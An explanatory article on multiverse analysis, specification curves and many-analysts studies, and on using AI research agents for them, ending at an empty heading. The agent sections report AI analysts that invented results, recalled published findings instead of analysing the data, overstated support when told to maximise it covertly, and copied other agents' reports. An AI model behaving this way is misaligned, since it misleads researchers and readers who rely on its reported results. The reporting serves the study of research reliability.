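# Multiverse analysis, specification curves and many-analysts designs as reporting requirements for research agents

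## What are multiverse analysis, specification curves and many-analysts studies?

Multiverse analysis, specification curves and many-analysts studies are ways to find out how much a research result depends on the analysts' choices. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of the analytic choices they judge reasonable and report all the results. A specification curve plots such results in order of size, and a panel underneath shows the choices behind each one. In a many-analysts study, independent teams analyse the same data to answer the same question, and the organisers compare the answers. The methods spread through psychology and the social sciences in the 2010s, after many published findings had failed to replicate.

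Research agents are AI systems that plan, code, run and write up an analysis or experiment with little human help. They face the same choices as human analysts and can work through far more of them, which raises the question of whether they should have to report their analyses this way.

### P-values and false positives

Much of the argument concerns the p-value. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. The model usually includes a null hypothesis, for example that a drug has no effect. If a drug trial gives p = .03, then a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least this large in about three trials out of a hundred, provided the model's other assumptions hold.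 This does not mean the drug has a 3% chance of being useless, and the p-value gives little information about how large the effect is.

By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below .05. A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists. If an analyst fixes the test in advance and the null hypothesis is true, false positives occur 5% of the time, a rate researchers accept when they use this threshold.

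The 5% holds for one test, but most data can be analysed in several ways. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) reviewed roughly 30 psychology articles to see how researchers handled implausibly fast reaction times. Some dropped the fastest 2.5% of responses, some dropped anything more than two standard deviations below the mean, and others set a cutoff at 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. All of these rules are defensible. A choice between two or more defensible options is called a fork, and a complete analysis, with one option picked at every fork, is a specification. The freedom to choose among specifications is analytic flexibility, which Simmons et al. call "researcher degrees of freedom".

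They simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect to see how this freedom changes the false-positive rate, counting how often at least one of the available analyses came out significant. Being able to choose between two correlated outcome measures or their average raised the rate from 5% to 9.5%. The option of adding ten more participants per group after a nonsignificant first look raised it to 7.7%, optional adjustment for gender to 11.7%, and the freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions to 12.6%. All four together raised it to 60.7%. They also ran a real experiment on 20 students and reported, truthfully but incompletely, that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people almost a year and a half younger (p = .040). Choosing what to report because of the results obtained is called selective reporting.

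### The garden of forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that even an honest analyst who runs only one test has reason to worry. They doubted that many researchers try test after test until something works. They thought a researcher more often looks at the data, makes a series of sensible decisions and runs a single test, but would have made different, equally sensible decisions if the data had looked different.

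Gelman and Loken write *y* for the data, *T* for the test and φ for all the choices about coding, exclusion and modelling. An analyst who settled φ beforehand computes *T*(*y*; φ). An analyst who fishes computes *T*(*y*; φ₁), *T*(*y*; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken were worried about a third case, in which the analyst computes only one test, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), but φ depends on the data.

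Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when it is about health care or the military. The expected pattern might appear only among men, which fits a theory that men are more ideological, or only among women, which fits a theory that women are more sensitive to context. In either case, the researcher would have a result that matches a hypothesis and wouldn't think they had done anything wrong.

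Suppose no effect exists, and the researcher looks at the averages and then tests only the sex with the stronger pattern. Each sex taken alone has a 95% chance of giving a non-significant result, so the chance that both do is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The researcher's single test is therefore significant 9.75% of the time, nearly double the nominal 5%. With five separate subgroups to choose from, the figure is about 23%. A p-value depends on what would happen in other possible data sets, so it is wrong when other data would have led the researcher to run a different test.

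The other main remedy is preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan before they see the data, but this doesn't show what results other reasonable plans would have given.

### Multiverse analysis

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) sets out the method by reanalysing two surveys, of 275 and 502 women, that Kristina Durante and colleagues published in 2013. The original paper reported that single women were less religious, and women in relationships more religious, at the fertile point of their menstrual cycle. The p-values for this interaction were .012 in the first survey and .004 in the second.

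Steegen et al. began the reanalysis by listing the data preparation steps that could be done in more than one way. To keep the alternatives fair, they took them where possible from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators.

| Fork | Examples of options | Options, Study 1 | Options, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cycle days count as high and low fertility | Days 7–14 against 17–25; days 9–17 against 18–25 | 5 | 5 |
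| How to estimate the start of the next period | From computed cycle length; from the length the woman reports | 2 | 3 |
| Where to put women "dating or involved with only one partner" | With single women; with women in relationships; leave them out | 3 | 3 |
| Whether to exclude irregular cycles | Keep all; exclude by computed length; exclude by reported length | 3 | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women unsure of their dates | Keep; exclude | 2 | 2 |

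Multiplying the options gives 180 combinations for the first study and 270 for the second. In each study, 60 combinations are inconsistent, for instance because they use computed cycle length to exclude women but reported cycle length to date their next period. Removing these leaves 120 data sets for the first study and 210 for the second. A finite set of specifications like this is the grid of the multiverse. Steegen et al. then ran the same test on every data set in the grid.

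In the first study, 7 of the 120 data sets, including the one used in the published analysis, gave a significant interaction for religiosity. That is about 6%, close to what chance alone would produce on average. In the second study, 88 of 210 data sets (42%) gave a significant interaction for religiosity. The share was 46% for the women's voting preferences and 49% for their social attitudes.

A multiverse analysis has no pass mark, so 42% neither confirms nor refutes the finding. But the analysis also shows which choices change the result. In the second study, most data sets that counted the "dating or involved" women as being in relationships gave no significant effect on religiosity, while the rules for excluding participants made little difference. Part of the problem was a badly worded survey question. A clearer answer option would have removed the choice of how to classify these women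 and cut the two grids to 40 and 70 data sets.

The count also depends on which forks are listed. Steegen et al. varied only the data preparation, not the statistical model, and they called the exercise inherently subjective because someone has to judge which options are reasonable.

### How to read a specification curve

A list of 210 p-values is hard to take in and omits effect sizes. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a three-step procedure: identify the reasonable specifications, plot all their estimates (the best-known step), and test whether the curve as a whole is compatible with no effect.

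Take an invented study in which a school district assigns pupils at random to a tutoring programme and asks how many points it adds to a test score. The analyst faces five forks with two options each:

- keep extreme scores or drop them
- use the first sitting of the test or the average of two sittings
- ignore prior grades or adjust for them
- leave out pupils with missing data or fill in the gaps statistically
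- ignore differences between schools or adjust for them

That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 specifications. The table shows eight of them, spaced along the curve from the lowest estimate to the highest. A dot means the specification uses the second option at that fork.

| Position on the curve | 1st | 6th | 11th | 16th | 17th | 22nd | 27th | 32nd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (points) | −0.65 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.35 | 2.95 | 3.60 | 4.20 |
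| p below .05? | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Extreme scores dropped | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| Two sittings averaged | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | | |
| Prior grades adjusted | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | |
| Missing data filled in | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | | |
| Schools adjusted | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | |

The first two rows correspond to the top panel of the plot, where each estimate is a point and the points rise from left to right. A reader would look at the range, how many estimates fall on each side of zero, and any sudden jump. This curve jumps from 1.20 to 2.35 between the 16th and 17th positions.

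The remaining rows correspond to the bottom panel and show why the estimates jump. Each column lines up with the estimate above it. In the row for extreme scores, the dots fill the left half and are absent from the right, so the result depends almost entirely on that decision. A few unusual pupils account for most of the apparent benefit. In the other rows, the dots appear on both sides, so those decisions matter less. (A published plot normally has a separate row for every option, so this one would have ten.) Without making an arithmetical mistake, one analyst could report only the 32nd specification and announce a significant gain of 4.2 points, while another could report only the first and announce a small loss.

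Simonsohn and his co-authors reanalysed a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, using 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most had the predicted sign, but very few were significant. The journal that published the claim had already printed four critical letters proposing alternative analyses in which the effect disappeared. With the specification curve, readers could see that the finding was fragile without first deciding which critic was right.

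The closely related term "vibration of effects" refers to how much an estimate changes when the analyst changes the model. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis across disciplines, describes work under that name as paying more attention to model structure than to data processing. It treats the specification curve as one way to display a multiverse, with more emphasis on statistical inference. In practice, the terms "specification curve" and "multiverse" often overlap.

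### Many-analysts studies

Both of these methods start from one group's list of forks, so they miss any fork that group did not think of. A many-analysts study gets its variety from different teams instead. The organisers give every team the same data and question, have each one work without seeing what the others do, and then compare the results. Teams in several fields have reached different results, and Short and colleagues attribute the spread to defensible choices rather than to error.

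In a many-analysts study, twenty teams might contribute only twenty specifications, far fewer than the 1,728 in the hurricane study, but some may rest on an idea that no single group would have had. Differences between results are harder to explain than in a grid, because two teams usually differ at many forks at once, while neighbouring points in a grid can differ at just one. The teams also have to be recruited and their time is expensive, which is one reason for the interest in using AI agents instead.

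### Research agents and how many people use them

Most research agents are built on coding agents, which use a large language model to read files, write and run code, and operate other programs on a computer. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a typical job. An economist puts some data sets in a folder and asks the agent how a minimum wage increase affected employment. The agent inspects the data, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and chooses an estimate to report. Suppose it looks at teenagers and at adults, finds a larger response among teenagers, and reports only the teenage result. Even if it computes that analysis correctly, describes it accurately and has no intention to mislead, the p-value will generally be invalid, for the reason Gelman and Loken gave.

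For Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 20% used coding agents more than once a week, including 39% of economists, 25% of political scientists and 6% of public health researchers. The recruits had signed up for a study that offered access to Anthropic's tools, so they were probably keener on coding agents than their colleagues. But the question covered only agents that run from the command line, so it missed people who used them solely through desktop apps.

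Those figures are also nine months old, and the market is changing fast. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) gives figures from a report by OpenAI and three universities on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Among active users of ChatGPT or Codex at outside organisations, the share using Codex rose from almost nothing in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026. Coding agents are much more common among software developers. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professionals, 90% used them at work at least weekly. None of these surveys measured how often agents choose the analysis themselves rather than code one that a person has specified.

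### Three different requirements

"Report all the analyses" can mean three different requirements, and an agent could meet any one of them while failing the other two.

A disclosure rule covers what the analyst did. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose every analysis they conducted and every p-value they computed. An agent could most obviously do this with a run log, which records everything it executed, including analyses it did not report. Gelman (2016) immediately objected in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, a comment on their statement, that a list of analyses is not enough, because a valid p-value also depends on what the analyst would have done with different data. An agent that studies a few plots and then runs a single test can disclose everything and still report a misleading p-value.

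A multiverse rule covers the analyses that the analyst could reasonably have run, including those nobody would otherwise have run. Simonsohn and his colleagues count a specification as reasonable if it fits the theory, is likely to be statistically valid and does not duplicate another. The rule partly answers Gelman's objection because it no longer matters which specification in the grid the data would have led the analyst to choose, though it still matters who drew up the grid and when. The rule also doesn't require the analyst to report anything they tried outside the grid.

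A many-analysts rule requires that other people or agents repeat the work independently. It is the only one of the three that adds outside judgement, but each new analyst can be as selective as the original one.

Suppose an agent in the tutoring study tried three specifications and wrote up only the most favourable one. Under a disclosure rule, readers would get all three estimates, and under a multiverse rule they would get all 32. Under a many-analysts rule, they would get one estimate from each new analyst, and some of these might come from specifications outside the 32.

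## How much do human teams disagree about the same data?

Human teams that analyse the same data separately mostly agree on the direction of an effect, but they often disagree about its size and whether it is statistically significant. On some contested questions, they disagree about the direction too.

### Red cards in football

For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams, of 61 analysts in total, the same records of professional footballers and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, each team commented on the other teams' methods without seeing their results and could then revise its own methods.

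The teams' estimates were odds ratios, which ran from 0.89 to 2.93 with a median of 1.31. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so 1 means no difference. Suppose players with very light skin get a red card in 4 of every 1,000 games. Players with very dark skin would then get one in 3.6 of every 1,000 games under the lowest estimate, 5.2 under the median and 11.6 under the highest.

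Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction, and nine found no significant relationship. This split somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because two teams with nearly the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of the .05 significance threshold. Still, the teams used 21 different combinations of covariates (the other variables an analyst adjusts for, such as a player's position).

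### Immigration and support for welfare

Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked a more contested question, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They gave 73 teams immigration figures and survey data from 31 countries, including answers to six questions about what governments should provide. They promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever the result, so that nobody had a reason to look for a striking one. Each team first reproduced a published analysis, then submitted a plan for its own and ran it.

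Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significant and negative, 17% significant and positive, and the rest not significant. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 held that the data could not test it.

Breznau and colleagues then examined the models to find out why the results differed. They identified 166 decisions and analysed the 107 that at least three teams had made. Those 107 decisions, together with the researchers' expertise and beliefs, left 95.2% of the variance in the estimates unexplained.

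Most of the variance behind that figure lay among each team's own models, so it does not measure disagreement between teams. The average team submitted 17.5 models, often one for each survey question and each measure of immigration. *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) puts the variance between teams at 11.2% of the total. The coded decisions and characteristics left 82.4% of this between-team variance unexplained. Unexplained variance can also come from coded decisions that matter only in combination, which are hard to detect with so few teams.

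Brain imaging data go through more processing steps than survey data. In a 2020 study by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, at least 65 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams processed the scans the same way, and their results again varied widely.

### Standard and nonstandard errors

The term "nonstandard error" comes from finance and refers to how much an estimate varies when different researchers analyse the same sample. A standard error, by contrast, measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers drew new samples and analysed each in the same way. For *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Albert Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same data.

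For the average of *n* independent observations with standard deviation σ, the standard error is σ/√*n*, so it shrinks as the sample grows. A simple measure of the nonstandard error is the standard deviation of the teams' estimates, which need not shrink as *n* grows. In the invented tutoring study, suppose the standard error is 1 point and five teams estimate the benefit at 0.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.5 points. Their estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.1. Four times as many pupils would halve the standard error, but the teams could still disagree about whether to drop extreme scores. Menkveld (2021) writes in *Nonstandard Errors I* that large data sets give precise estimates provided researchers agree on how to measure what interests them.

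Menkveld and his colleagues found that nonstandard errors were sizeable, though smaller for research that was easier to reproduce or that reviewers rated more highly. Rounds of peer feedback reduced these errors. Participants underestimated how much their results would differ.

Other researchers have tried to add the two kinds of error together. According to the Stockholm School of Economics, work by Anna Dreber Almenberg, Magnus Johannesson and their co-authors implies that published standard errors should be about twice as large. If the sources of error are independent, their variances add:

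total error = √(standard error² + additional error²)

Doubling the total error requires an additional error about 1.7 times the standard error. But that additional error includes the choice of population and research design as well as the choice of analysis, so it overestimates the nonstandard error alone.

### A random sample of published claims

The organisers of these studies may have chosen questions that invite disagreement. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this problem by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They took one claim from each and gave it to at least five analysts, along with the data and the original article. The analysts completed 504 reanalyses.

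The table gives effect sizes in Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Effect sizes within 0.05 of the original | 34% |
| Effect sizes within 0.20 of the original | 57% |
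| Claims that every reanalyst supported | 34% |
| Claims that more than half of the reanalysts supported | 80% |

If every claim had the same 74% chance of support from each analyst, all five analysts would support about 22% of claims (0.74⁵). The actual figure of 34% suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis while others are fragile. That figure also depends on the number of analysts, since each additional one might disagree.

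Reanalysts unanimously supported the original conclusion in nearly half of the experiments but in less than a third of the observational studies, probably because experiments leave analysts fewer choices. Analysts with more statistical expertise did not get closer to the original results, and claims based on large samples were no more robust than other claims.

The reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects than the original authors, with a median of 0.35 against 0.43. Either selective reporting in the original papers or reanalysts' hopes of finding something new would produce this pattern. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce the gap but do little to reduce the spread.

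The study probably makes published research look more robust than it is. Its sample left out papers whose data were unavailable or whose original results could not be reproduced, and reading the original article may have drawn analysts towards its methods.

### Were the teams answering the same question?

Two teams can also get different results because they are estimating different things. The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl made this objection to the red-card study in 2021. The organisers had not specified an estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. Auspurg and Brüderl found at least four interpretations of the research question in the teams' reports.

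| Reading of the question | How a team would answer it |
|---|---|
| Do players with darker skin get more red cards? | Compare the raw rates without adjustment |
| Do referees treat otherwise similar players differently? | Adjust for position and other influences on fouls |
| What best predicts red cards? | Add variables that improve the model's fit, then see whether skin tone still matters |
| Do the data hold anything unexpected? | Try unusual methods |

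Suppose players with darker skin play in defence more often, and defenders get more red cards. Raw red-card rates will then differ by skin tone even if every referee is impartial. A team that compares raw rates and a team that adjusts for position can report different numbers and both be right.

Auspurg and Brüderl chose the question about unequal treatment and ran 486 specifications. The estimated odds ratios were all above 1, with a median of 1.28, close to the original teams' 1.31. The standard deviation across specifications was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams.

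This comparison makes their argument look slightly stronger than it is. Two people designed the whole grid and used only one type of regression, while two extreme estimates inflated the spread among the teams. A fairer test uses the ten original teams that were clearly studying unequal treatment. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10, so different readings of the question probably did cause much of the spread.

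But estimates that fall in a narrow range can still be wrong. The data did not include each player's minutes on the pitch, and Auspurg and Brüderl thought that gaps like this could explain the whole apparent effect.

The sociologist Per Engzell raised a similar objection to the immigration study. Breznau and Rinke replied that they wanted to copy a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a general hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They agreed that sharper questions might reduce the spread, but said nobody yet had evidence of how much.

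In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) had 146 teams estimate the effect of the same policy three times. When teams had few constraints, the interquartile range of their estimates (the width of the middle half) was 3.1 percentage points. It rose to 4.0 when the organisers prescribed a research design, largely because teams did not follow the design exactly. It fell to 2.4 when the organisers also supplied cleaned data. Huntington-Klein and colleagues concluded that data cleaning, which papers often describe only briefly, has a critical influence on results.

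In the Nature study by Aczel and colleagues, the organisers told analysts which data, exclusions or measures to use for the effect-size comparison wherever the original paper had several results for the same claim. Most of the new estimates still differed from the original by more than 0.05. Clearer questions would remove some of the disagreement, perhaps most of it in a case like the red-card study, but teams with the same question and the same design still get different answers.

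### Did the results follow the teams' politics?

Before the immigration study began, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) used the answers to classify 31 of the 71 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration.

The two groups' average estimates were close, at 0.014 and −0.019 on a standardised scale. But 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, Borjas and Breznau estimated the gap between the averages at 0.085 (p = .008). A gap of that size would move a team from the 16th percentile of estimates to the 63rd.

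They traced about two-thirds of it to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the survey questions into one outcome
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as yearly net migration
- whether to use a multilevel model to account for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Other participants had rated each team's methods without seeing its results, and they gave lower average scores to both the pro- and anti-immigration teams than to the moderates.

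In 2022, Breznau and a different group of co-authors found that researchers' beliefs explained almost none of the variation in teams' estimates. Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 regression hid the effect of beliefs because it adjusted for modelling choices. If politics affects a team's estimate through its choice of model, comparing only teams with similar models removes that effect.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged the new finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. The adjustment for discipline compares teams with others of a similar disciplinary background, so a team alone in its category has no comparison and drops out. Auspurg and Brüderl reported that this had effectively excluded four teams, with 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. When they restored these teams, the effect was no longer significant. They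 also found that 81 of 84 specifications showed no effect distinguishable from zero, as quoted in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau denied making a coding error and stood by their conclusions. They also pointed out that Auspurg and Brüderl had published checks of more than ten studies and found all of them fragile, and took this as a sign that the critics might be biased themselves.

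Borjas and Breznau had also run a specification curve, in which 88% of 883 models showed an effect of ideology at a looser threshold of p < .10. Both sides had done what advocates of multiverse analysis recommend, but they reached opposite conclusions because they included different specifications. The effect of ideology remains unproven because only nine teams were anti-immigration and the difference before adjustment was small. Experimenters can't randomly assign political views to human researchers, but they can do something similar with AI agents.

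### What a many-analysts study can and cannot show

In the immigration study, 59 of the 166 decisions appeared in the work of only one or two teams, so a multiverse built by any single team would probably have missed many of them. Some decisions are so small that analysts do not notice making them, and nobody can list those in advance.

Separate teams also write separate code. In the immigration study, some results changed after the organisers failed to reproduce them and found coding mistakes. In a multiverse, one mistake in the shared code can affect every specification without making any of them stand out. A multiverse also produces an estimate for every specification whether or not the question makes sense, while a team can object to the task itself. One team tested the survey measures, decided they could not support a reliable test and ran no further models.

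A many-analysts study also shows how popular each approach is among its participants, while a multiverse usually counts common and rare specifications equally. But the participants are volunteers, and there are seldom many for each question. Aczel and colleagues stopped at five per claim because they judged that they could manage at most 500 recruits. More than 1,100 people signed up, but only 459 submitted an analysis on time. Five results are too few to show the full range of reasonable answers.

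The largest gap in the evidence is what teams do before they submit anything. Aczel and colleagues let analysts run as many analyses as they liked before reaching a single conclusion. The teams in the immigration study submitted up to 124 models each, but Borjas and Breznau had no record of the models that teams tried and discarded, so they could not tell whether a team chose its model before seeing any results or kept trying models until it liked the answer. They suggest that future experiments track every step an analyst takes, which is difficult with people but much easier with research agents that keep a run log.

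## Can AI agents stand in for independent research teams?

AI agents can show at little expense that a question has more than one defensible answer, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that it has only one, since repeated runs of a model may agree just because they share the same training and tendencies.

### Nearly 5,000 runs on three data sets

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, built AI analysts from two Claude and two Qwen3 language models. Each analyst received a data set, a hypothesis and an estimand, and made all the other choices itself. The data sets were the red-card data, data from a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys, which the analysts used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

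Unlike the original red-card teams, all the analysts working on a data set had the same estimand, yet their results still varied widely. On the election surveys, the direction of the effect varied even among runs that passed a quality check.

In early trials, some AI analysts invented their results, and others recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. Bertran and his co-authors therefore had another agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The auditor rejected 18% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% of those by Qwen3 Coder. Sonnet's analyses may have been better, or the auditor may have been biased towards them because it was built on the same model.

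The experiment also varied the persona, the part of the prompt that sets the analyst's attitude.

| What the prompt told the analyst | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Nothing either way | 23% |
| The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Maximise the support by any means, and don't mention this in the report | 57% |

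Analysts given a prior belief behaved much like neutral ones, but those told to find support for the hypothesis searched through specifications and overstated their findings far more often. The share of runs in which the analyst declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most determined personas, depending on the data set. The audit narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Unlike in the immigration study, the experimenters assigned each analyst's attitude and held everything else fixed, so the instructions must have caused the difference.

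Agents can also test how much a written method leaves to the analyst. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's description of its red-card analysis and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to. The estimates clustered around the team's own, so the gaps in the description mattered little here. However, the red-card study is well known, and its results may have been in the models' training data.

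### The same prompt can give different answers

Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models from three companies analyse records of government appointments in a Canadian province. They ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompting method and temperature ten times. Runs with identical settings gave different results, even at temperature zero.

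Many of the differences began in data preparation, such as how the code broke ties when sorting records or handled missing values. These small choices produced distinct clusters of estimates that differed in sign as well as size. Most runs found no significant relationship, as did a human analysis of the same records, but a few could have led a reader to conclude that there was one. Cui and Alexander recommend running any such analysis several times, with models from at least two providers, and looking at the whole distribution of results.

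*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) audited more than 300 papers but analyzed each one only once, so nobody knows how much its lists of choices or its results would change in a second run.

### 150 agents and six questions about the stock market

*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) adapted the design of Menkveld's study of 164 finance teams. In the experiment, 150 agents tested six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Code, 100 with the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6. The experiment cost $1,558 in model fees and took about 25 hours, while the human study took roughly 27 person-years.

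Each agent first worked alone, then revised its report after written comments from two AI reviewers, and revised it again after reading the five reports the reviewers rated highest. The table gives the interquartile range of the estimates at each stage, in percent per year, and the analytical choice that explained the most variance before any revisions.

| What may have changed over time | Working alone | After AI review | After reading top reports | Most influential fork | Variance explained |
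|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realised spread (a trader's gross profit from that gap) | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
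| Effect of trades on the price | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 | Which measure to use | 62% |

Almost all the disagreement about trading volume came from whether agents counted dollars or shares. The 90 agents that counted dollars found growth of about 6% a year, and the 60 that counted shares found a fall of nearly 5%. Both results could be right because the fund's price had roughly doubled. Within each group, the estimates hardly differed, so telling the agents which measure to use would have removed nearly all the disagreement. No single instruction would have done the same for market efficiency or the realised spread, where no one choice explained more than 17% of the variance.

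Agents built on the same model also tended to choose the same measure. To judge market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures whether one price movement helps to predict the next. Every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long intervals. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao also tested 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares. A researcher who used only those agents would have seen almost no sign that the answer depends on whether volume is measured in shares or dollars.

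### Peer review, copying and isolation

AI peer review barely changed the spread of estimates. After reading the reviews, 42% of the agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. But the reviewers raised different problems with different reports, and across all six hypotheses, 28% of estimates moved towards the median while 36% moved away from it.

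Human teams responded differently. Donovan (2026), discussing a related paper at a finance conference, noted that four rounds of feedback narrowed the interquartile range among the 164 teams by 47%. The rounds included written reviews and a look at the best papers, but according to Gao and Xiao, each round accounted for a roughly similar share of the narrowing.

Reading the top reports had a much larger effect on the agents. Variation across agents fell sharply for the quoted spread and the effect of trades on prices, and less for the realised spread. It did not change for trading volume, and it rose for market efficiency and volatility, where the reports introduced options that agents applied inconsistently.

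Much of the movement looks like imitation. The five top reports disagreed about how to measure trading volume: two used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for either measure, most of the switching should have gone in one direction. AI reviewers had picked the reports, so even the agents that did converge may only have been following the reviewers' preferences.

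In trial runs where agents shared a file system, some also copied other agents' reports without being invited to. Gao and Xiao then put each agent in a container, a sealed workspace with access to the data but not to other agents' files. Without that precaution, an organiser could mistake copying for replication. Web access creates a similar problem, because every agent could find the same published answer.

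### How agents compare with human teams on the same data

Isolating agents stops them from copying one another during a study, but it can't remove what they learned in training. To see how much that matters, researchers need to have agents and people answer the same questions with the same data.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, did this with the data, hypotheses and instructions from the study of 164 human teams. The data were confidential, so they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 only a description of the data, had it write the analysis code, and ran the code themselves. After 158 such runs, they compared the model's choices with the human teams'. Slides by Huang and colleagues give these figures for the hypothesis about market efficiency:

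| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average the relative change from each period to the next | 58% | 0% |
| Fit a linear trend | 36% | 100% |
| Use daily figures | 32% | 1% |
| Trim or cap outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Drop the start and end of the trading day | 24% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 never used the method that most human teams used, and neither did any of Gao and Xiao's 150 Claude agents. Gao and Xiao suspected that their own instructions were the reason, since requesting an average change per year may have suggested a trend line. But GPT-5.2 received the same instructions as the human teams, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

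The agents' narrower choices did not always lead to less varied estimates. The interquartile range of the GPT-5.2 estimates was smaller than that of the human teams' estimates for three hypotheses, about the same for one and larger for two. When Huang and colleagues replaced each human and AI estimate with the result of the closest specification in a common grid, the agents' range was smaller for all six. Some of the spread in the agents' original estimates must therefore have come from details outside the grid, possibly including coding errors.

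One of the simpler hypotheses shows why agreement among AI runs can mislead. It concerned the yearly change in the share of trading done on behalf of clients, which the data identified directly. At least 80% of the GPT-5.2 runs estimated a change of about −3.7% a year, while the middle half of the human estimates ran from −3.5% to −2.4%. A reader who saw only the AI results would think the number was settled, although most human teams found a smaller decline.

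The human teams were not necessarily right, because averaging daily relative changes can badly distort an annual figure. When Huang and his co-authors ran the human teams' choices through the grid, some of the results fell below −100,000% a year. Menkveld (2026), in a post also called *AI "Errors"*, described avoiding this problem, as the agents did, as a benevolent kind of error. The comparison shows that agents differ from people, but someone still has to judge whether each difference is for the better.

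Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) are more optimistic. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, they report that agents capture much of the analytical variation among human researchers. The results are compatible because agents can reproduce many human disagreements and still miss a common human method entirely.

### How many independent analysts is that?

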